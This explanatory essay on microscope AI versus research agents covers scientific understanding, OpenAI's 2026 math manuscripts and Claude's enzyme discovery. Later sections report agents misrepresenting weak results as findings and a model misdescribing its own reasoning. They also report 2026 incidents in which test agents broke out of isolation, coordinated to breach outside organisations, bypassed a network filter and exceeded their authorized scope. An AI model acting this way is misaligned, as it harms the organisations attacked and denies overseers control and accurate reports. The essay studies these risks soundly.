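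AlphaFold is far narrower than the powerful system Hubinger had in mind, and it gained millions of users before researchers had done much to examine its internals. For a stronger STEM AI, he considered it essential to check that the model thinks only about technical problems, but not sufficient, because such a model could still design another that thinks about people. He suggested either ruling out all internal optimization, as microscope AI does, or ensuring that any internal optimizer is "myopic", meaning that it doesn't choose its outputs for their later consequences.

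Hubinger's larger worry was that a STEM AI, which can't help with alignment, might produce technology that makes powerful AI easier to build but no safer. He thought developers might be able to reduce this risk by focusing on projects that could help with alignment, such as simulating a human brain, but he wasn't sure.

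## What it takes for AI to contribute to scientific understanding

Biologists who use AlphaFold know more about proteins, but they may not understand folding any better. Microscope AI depends on this difference between knowledge and understanding, because in its second step people act on what they have understood. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference with an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. The oracle would transform technology, but they argue that scientists would still want to understand how it made its predictions.

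### Understanding as an ability

Philosophers haven't always thought that understanding deserved their attention. Carl Hempel, who did much to define scientific explanation, considered understanding a psychological by-product of research. Physicists took it more seriously. Lord Kelvin tested his understanding of a subject by whether he could make a mechanical model of it, and Erwin Schrödinger stressed the ability to visualize it.

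Krenn and colleagues use a later account by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who regard models and pictures as tools for understanding. Their account has two parts:

1. People can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it.
2. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognize its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms without exact calculation.

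The Nanog rule from BPNet meets this standard. Suppose two Nanog sites are 21 letters apart, which is two full turns of the DNA helix. A biologist who knows the rule can see that inserting five letters between them would put the sites on opposite sides of the helix and probably weaken their cooperation, while inserting ten would nearly restore it. A colleague who has BPNet but not the rule would have to run the model on each sequence, and would understand less than the biologist even if their predictions were more accurate.

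Understanding in this sense doesn't guarantee that people can stop using the model. The company in the yeast example understood the spacing rule but kept running the network, so a project can meet de Regt and Dieks's standard for understanding and still fail the fourth test.

A discovery can also be valuable without adding any understanding. Krenn and colleagues imagine a computer finding the best battery material yet. If chemists couldn't apply the principle behind it elsewhere without more computation, they would have gained no new understanding. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues put AlphaFold in the same category, but said it might later help people understand protein folding.

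### Microscope, muse and agent

Krenn and colleagues surveyed dozens of scientists about how computers had helped them understand something new, and used the answers to define three roles for AI.

A computer acts as a *computational microscope* when it provides information that experiments can't yet obtain. This definition is broader than Olah's because it includes ordinary simulations, which follow equations that people wrote. In one example, simulations of the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 revealed new functions of the sugar chains on its spike protein, which behave differently depending on whether the protein is open or closed. Biologists could then apply this insight to other molecules without repeating the full simulation.

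A computer acts as a *source of inspiration* when it produces something surprising that people then explain. Researchers using a computer to search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure expected densely packed NH₃ but found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. They recognized this as spontaneous ionization, a common process in acid-base chemistry, and turned it into a principle that chemists can use without a computer.

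Krenn and colleagues put the inspection of trained networks in this second category, so what Olah calls a microscope is mostly a muse in their scheme. In 2022, they listed several such projects, including the first study of AlphaZero's chess concepts, and noted that all of the extracted concepts were already known. They considered finding unknown concepts the most important challenge, and the grandmaster study was a direct attempt to do so.

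Scientists can also make a computer's solutions easier to understand from the start. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026), Krenn says his group once needed weeks to understand a quantum optics experiment that its program had designed. De Regt's work led the group to build Theseus, a program that represents experiments as graphs and removes unnecessary parts. People can usually understand its solutions immediately. In one case, without having to interpret a neural network, they saw why a method for entangling qubits worked and extended it to more complicated quantum systems.

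In the third role, the computer is an *agent of understanding*, which gains new understanding by itself and can apply it in new situations. Krenn and colleagues found no examples of this in their survey or in the literature. Such an agent would have to do much more than predict data, though it needn't act in the world.

### Testing for an agent of understanding

Krenn and colleagues propose two conditions, either of which would show that a machine has gained scientific understanding. The first is that it can recognize the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context. The second is that it can transfer its understanding to a human expert.

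The second condition leads to a test with three participants. A teacher, either human or machine, explains a theory and its consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. The teacher passes if the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations across a range of nontrivial cases.

Because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, a machine that fails to meet them might still understand something too complicated to teach. Krenn and colleagues believed that a machine with true understanding should always be able to teach it. Krenn and Champion are less confident, since a machine with far more memory and speed may not need the simplified models people rely on.

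Their experience with gravitational wave detectors supports this doubt. An AI system produced more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than the ones physicists had developed over decades. The researchers could confirm the calculations, but after half a year of analysis they still didn't understand why the designs worked.

Krenn and Champion also point out that the test needs people for every trial, so it can't assess machines on a large scale. The first condition is hard to automate too, because everything a computer does is calculation, so it isn't obvious what "without exact calculation" means for one. Barman, Caron and colleagues, including de Regt, addressed the problem of measuring understanding in *Towards a benchmark for scientific understanding in humans and machines* (2024).

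A benchmark is a standard set of questions, so it is much easier to repeat than a conversation with a referee. One based on de Regt's criterion might describe two Nanog sites and ask what would happen if someone inserted five letters between them. But a correct answer might not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) describes how the language model BERT came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments by using accidental patterns in the questions. People taking the same test usually don't notice such patterns. Questions about newly discovered rules would be harder to answer from memory, but someone would first have to discover enough rules to fill a benchmark.

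Krenn and Champion suggest that people might learn more from a "Teacher AI" than from inspecting a network. They point out that we find out what another person knows by asking them rather than by examining their neurons. A Teacher AI would answer questions, draw diagrams, set exercises and track what the student had understood.

This could solve much of the extraction problem, but it would give up the main safety advantage of microscope AI. A teacher chooses explanations for their effect on the student, which prediction alone does not require. Physicists could check a detector's sensitivity with separate software, so it would be hard for the machine to mislead them about whether a design works. It would be harder to check whether its explanation was the real reason or just a convincing one.

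### Does opacity prevent understanding?

Microscope AI is based on the assumption that people must see inside a model to extract its knowledge. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of outside evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, usually limits understanding more than the model's opacity does. Until scientists have that evidence, they can learn from the model only how the phenomenon might happen.

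Even a perfect account of the Alzheimer's classifier, for example, couldn't establish whether the disease or the handling of the blood had changed the fragment lengths it relied on, which would require new samples. But researchers had to learn that the classifier relied on length before they knew which link to test. Sullivan's view allows for this. In a later restatement, she says that the details of a model's workings matter less than the high-level features it relies on, and much interpretability research tries to find such features.

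Räz and Beisbart (2022) reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that Sullivan's argument works only for a weak kind of understanding. They argue that people's poor understanding of a network limits how well they can explain a phenomenon with it. The orbit transformer seems to support them, because its designers knew that Newton's laws had generated the data but couldn't tell from that whether the model had learned those laws. Sullivan could answer that the designers found out by testing how the model generalized, without reading its activations.

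A related dispute is about what kind of model a neural network is. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares networks to toy models, which can teach scientists something despite being very unlike the real system. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, instead treats them as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity, as Kepler's ellipses do, without deriving it from a deeper theory. On that view, Liu's Keplerian transformer was a legitimate scientific model, though a physicist would still want Newton's law.

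Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, gives a different reason for thinking that opacity often doesn't matter. He uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, where scientists look for promising ideas, and the context of justification, where they show that an idea is right. An opaque model can suggest where to look as long as the finding has separate support.

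Duede's main case is the knot project. The network did far better than chance, so the mathematicians had good reason to look for a connection. Their theorem rests on a proof that does not refer to the network. If the network had been wrong, they would have wasted time but not published a false theorem. Duede contrasts this with protein folding, where the model's output is the scientific claim, so its opacity is a problem.

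Duede's argument is strongest in mathematics, because a proof can replace the network's evidence entirely. In biology, independent support has to come from laboratory work, and most candidate motifs from protein models don't have it yet. Interpreting the model may help by producing a better list of candidates, but the argument doesn't require it.

Outside evidence can't justify skipping the first step of microscope AI, which is to check that the predictor contains no dangerous optimization. Whether it does is a fact about the network itself, so experiments on proteins or knots can't settle it. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* (2022), Sullivan argues that when a mistaken scientific claim would do more harm, scientists need both stronger outside evidence and a more transparent model.

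### Illusions of understanding

People can be wrong about whether they understand something. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe four ways scientists imagine using AI: as an Oracle that digests the literature, a Surrogate that supplies data, a Quant that analyzes data too complex for people, and an Arbiter that reviews papers. Microscope AI is closest to the Quant.

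They start from the fact that people rely on others' knowledge and easily mistake it for their own. In one experiment they cite, people who read that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about it. Other studies found similar overconfidence in people who had searched the internet and in students who had answered test questions with AI help.

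Messeri and Crockett call this the illusion of explanatory depth and describe two others. Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, but they consider only those that suit their AI tools. Under the illusion of objectivity, they believe a tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, but it reflects its training data and developers.

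Interpretability could make the first illusion worse. A feature labeled "splice site" feels like an explanation, but language models have written equally good labels for features of random networks. The second illusion is a risk when biologists examine only the features that match a database. These illusions are mistaken beliefs about one's own knowledge, so Messeri and Crockett don't expect better models to fix them. Their recommendations include research teams with varied training and backgrounds.

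Much of the cited experimental evidence on overconfidence comes from members of the public and students, so it may exaggerate the risk for specialists. De Regt's criterion also suggests a simple check against overconfidence, in which a researcher writes down what she expects a feature to do, and why, before running the model on a new sequence. If her predictions keep turning out wrong, she doesn't understand the feature as well as she thought.

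### A move without an explanation

Suppose a grandmaster who has studied AlphaZero's puzzles faces a new position and plays the same move AlphaZero would. When asked why, he can only say that it looked right.

It is unclear whether the grandmaster meets de Regt's criterion. He recognizes a good move without exact calculation, but he can't state a theory that the move follows from. He would fail the test with a teacher and a referee because he has no explanation to offer. AlphaZero would fail for the same reason, even though it may have taught him something.

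Some changes to the position would better test whether the grandmaster understands the move. In the earlier example, White's queen sacrifice works because Black has pushed a pawn to h6. If the examiner returns the pawn to h7 and the grandmaster no longer wants to sacrifice, he has grasped part of what makes the move good, even if he can't explain it. If he still sacrifices, he has probably memorized a pattern.

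Heidari and Mohseni (2026) offer a more detailed standard in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They divide understanding into comprehension (being able to explain a claim), critical assessment (being able to challenge it and reject it if necessary) and capability retention (keeping the skills to work without a particular AI system). The grandmaster has capability retention but lacks comprehension. How much critical assessment he has depends on how he does when the position changes.

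They also cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who described science as a tradition that includes skills people can't fully write down. By that standard the grandmaster's skill is worth having, and coaches could pass it on through puzzles. But the skill is a weaker basis for microscope AI, because if AlphaZero's preference were a mistake, he would have absorbed the mistake too, and nobody could find it by examining his reasons. In chess he might lose a game, but someone who made medical or military decisions this way could do serious harm.

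### A proof that nobody follows

The second case is the reverse. A machine writes a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The checker accepts the proof, but no mathematician can state its main idea. OpenAI's release of machine-written mathematics in October 2026 has made this a practical concern.

Duede's worry about opacity hardly arises, because the checker justifies the theorem no matter what produced the proof. Mathematicians still have to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Heidari and Mohseni call such a result *verified* but not *understood*. It becomes understood once members of the community can explain, defend and challenge it.

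Mathematicians faced a milder version of this problem in the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map by using a computer to check more cases than any person could. Heidari and Mohseni think mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program. A proof written entirely by a machine may have no strategy that anyone recognizes.

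The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, lists both certainty and an understanding of why a result is true among the purposes of proof. It suggests that mathematical organizations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in machine-made results.

This case also shows a limit of interpretability. Anyone who knows Lean can follow each step of a Lean proof, but that doesn't reveal the idea behind it. Similarly, a reader could check every line of a perfect translation of a neural network into readable code and still be unable to predict what the network would do without running it.

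One could object that this hardly matters if the result is correct. People already depend on experts for nearly everything, and doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when people depend on an expert, at least one person understands the matter and can answer questions about it. They don't object to using verified results in the meantime, and concede that explaining results that already work takes time away from finding new ones.

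They assume for the sake of argument that AI does the core tasks of science better than people, so their case doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. They hold that people need understanding to correct errors and decide together what to do, and they also value it for its own sake. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025) includes the similar view that scientists should extract as much human insight as they can, even from systems that surpass them.

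Heidari and Mohseni want papers to state whether anyone can explain an AI-found result, and whether an argument depends on a result nobody understands. If machines verify results faster than people can explain them, the share of results that people understand will shrink. Heidari and Mohseni would therefore start with the results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, and those that many other findings depend on.

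## Competition from AI agents that do the research themselves

Hubinger and Gwern doubted that people using extracted knowledge could keep up with agents at jobs such as running a factory or trading at high speed. By late 2026 AI agents were also doing research and writing up the results, so they competed with microscope AI as a source of knowledge.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. An earlier OpenAI collection, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, contained ten results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model worked on about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took as much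 computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists both and reports that OpenAI's independent advisory group of mathematicians has not endorsed the findings.

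Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, covers about 42% of the main results, or about 156 of 372 if each family has one main result. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one had undermined the other two, and revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but with some errors, possibly serious ones.

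Even if most of the proofs are right, people may be slow to learn much from them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favorite problems among those solved but couldn't make sense of the paper. Such readers still have to extract the idea, but from a manuscript instead of a network's activations.

OpenAI seems to accept this. On October 26 it announced three more results, including a claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow algorithms for certain problems must be. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI asked outside experts, including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, to write explanations. Another of the three results concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the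 mathematics behind particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists is keeping it private until they are convinced it is correct, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

### An enzyme system and an earlier discoverer

Mathematics has never been the main hope for microscope AI, but Anthropic has also used agents on DNA data, the kind that Evo 2 learned from. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company says its model Claude made the discovery with only high-level direction from scientists. The scientists had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

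About 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how one agent, reading raw DNA, noticed a long series of evenly spaced repeats near the gene for one enzyme. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but the arrangement around it appeared to be new. Anthropic's laboratory then found that the repeats produce a series of short RNAs. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

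A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. They had not published their findings but had described them to Claude while using it to write code and edit drafts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that these conversations covered a draft of Mestre's dissertation and an analysis of the same 2022 RNA data that Claude later used. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user's conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre concedes that he can't be sure his work played any part.

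The finding therefore does poorly on the first of the four tests, at least for specialists. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field already knew about these systems. But if Claude found the system independently, its agents took less than a day to notice something that a specialist had considered worth years of study.

The result does better on the other tests. The agents reported it in English, and nobody had to train a sparse autoencoder or guess what a feature meant. A biologist can now look for the same arrangement in other viruses without running Claude. Agents can therefore also supply knowledge that people use for themselves, and this difficulty for microscope AI is largely missing from the 2020 comparison.

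### How much research agents can do

The companies' own figures suggest that agents have taken over a growing share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete. People still set the priorities. Over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

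In an independent test, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) took two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, and gave the central question of each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

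The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions similar to the authors' own, then ruled them out using small or artificial datasets and presented these weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats. A second attempt at one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

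Two papers are a very small sample, since an agent that succeeded half the time would fail on both one time in four. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the failures are informative because the logs record how they happened, and OpenAI's mathematical results don't contradict them. OpenAI published 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, or roughly one for every eleven problems. That is an excellent rate if a computer can check each proof, but a poor one if a laboratory had to spend months testing all 4,000 answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic draws a similar contrast between mathematics, where checking is quick, and the life sciences, where it is expensive.

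Agents have made some progress in the laboratory sciences too. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that Claude can design proteins that bind to chosen targets at least as well as leading experts. For one target, 40% of its designs worked, compared with 3.7% for people in an earlier competition, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. The comparison is loose because Claude was not part of that competition. Even so, a person working from a few rules extracted from a protein model would have trouble matching Claude's rate, and a drug company that wants a binder may not care whether anyone can explain why it binds.

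### What an agent's explanation leaves out

One reason to examine a network's activations, even when an agent can explain its findings, is that a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found planned rhymes, Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

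This doesn't matter for discoveries that people can check independently, such as a proof or a series of DNA repeats. But even a proof can come with the wrong explanation. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for moving fluids, came with a paper and a computer-checkable version in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match, Hindustan Times reports. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who read the paper would therefore learn an argument that the computer had not checked.

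An agent's account is also weak evidence of where an idea came from. Mestre said it would take a closer look at what Claude did to tell whether his work had guided it. OpenAI published summaries of its model's reasoning for only ten families of results, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company withheld the prompts. Reading a model's internals might in principle help settle such disputes, but circuit tracing follows one prompt at a time, and the enzyme search involved 950 agents working for most of a day.

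The case for microscope AI is stronger when the knowledge is in a model that doesn't use language. BPNet, for example, learned Nanog's 10.5-base-pair spacing but couldn't output a description of it. An agent built on a language model has no special access to what BPNet learned, so it would have to run experiments on the network or go back to the original data.

Searching the data directly is often easier than interpreting a model trained on it, which leaves fewer uses for microscope AI. In the enzyme search, Claude's agents wrote ordinary software and looked at sequences, without using a DNA model. An agent could probably also write something like MEPP, which found a similar pattern without a neural network. Microscope AI would still be useful for patterns that are too faint or scattered for such a search and that a network can detect only after training on trillions of DNA letters. But those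 patterns are also the hardest for people to put into words.

### Agents that read other models

People could also combine the two approaches by having agents interpret science models. So far, language models have mostly done single steps in a procedure that people designed, such as describing protein features for Simon and Zou or writing EVEE's explanations. An agent that did the whole job would choose which layers to study, train the autoencoders, discard artifacts and propose experiments. There seems to be no published case in which an agent did all of this with a biological model and an experiment then confirmed a new principle.

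Simon and Zou's autoencoders have 61,440 features across six layers, more than any team of biologists would want to go through by hand. Claude's enzyme search used about 210 million tokens for 200,000 enzymes, or roughly 1,000 tokens each. At that rate, agents could take a first look at every feature for about 65 million tokens. This would remove much of the work of reading the features, but candidates would still have to be tested in cells.

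The failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw would be especially harmful here. Autoencoders produce convincing features even for random networks, so an interpreter has to be quick to suspect its own results and willing to start over. The agents in that test instead kept unpromising approaches and added caveats. People could limit the damage by requiring fixed controls, such as data that the agent never sees and a copy of the model with random weights.

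Some of the original safety benefit would remain. The predictor would still take no actions, and a person could still decide what to do with an extracted rule. If the rule is short, scientists can test it on new data or in living cells without trusting the agent that found it. An agent that only interprets models also needs much less freedom than one that runs a laboratory or a company, because it can work on a closed system that holds the network, the data and some software.

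But microscope AI was meant to avoid relying on agents, and this arrangement depends on one. The problem is worst when the agent inspects the predictor for dangerous optimization. A report that nothing dangerous exists anywhere in a network is much harder to check than a claim that a feature detects a binding site, which a biologist can check. If the agent missed something or left it out, the people reading its report might never find out. A fixed procedure in which a language model only labels features would be safer, because the model wouldn't choose what to investigate or run any code.

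### The 2026 incidents and pauses

Closed systems have also proved less secure than their designers hoped. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

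Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of reinforcement learning and a hold on its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training. In response, OpenAI paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

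Hubinger's comparison counted the disadvantages of a microscope for its developers, but it left out the losses that developers of agents might suffer from halted training and canceled releases. A model that predicts DNA letters and has no tools can't break into another company, so its developers would have avoided these particular losses, which is a strong argument for microscope AI that has emerged since 2020.

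But the losses were small compared with what the agents achieved. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the company began training the model behind its mathematical results on August 28, the day it lifted the hold on its largest run. It announced the model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the solution took about 88 hours. A delay of a few weeks does little to help a competitor whose method has never produced a comparable proof. To change the comparison, pauses would have to last much longer, or governments would have to make agents far more expensive to run.

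Microscope AI would also face interruptions, since Hubinger's rule requires its developers to halt whenever they find optimization. Some restrictions on agents would apply to it too. Anthropic blocks protein design on Claude Fable 5 because the same ability could help someone build a biological weapon, and knowledge extracted from a protein model could be misused in the same way.

No developer seems to have adopted microscope AI because of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with stronger safeguards and promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but they continued to build agents. Bengio's organization LawZero was already working on a system without goals, though people would use its answers directly. Goodfire and its partners do study the internals of predictive models, but they cite new discoveries and better medicine as their reasons, not a wish to replace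 agents.

Mathematicians have made the strongest public demand for understanding over results. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that the race to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that the advisory group has asked companies to stop testing private models on hard open problems, and that it described the October release as the beginning of human understanding of the work. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops where mathematicians will study what the model wrote.
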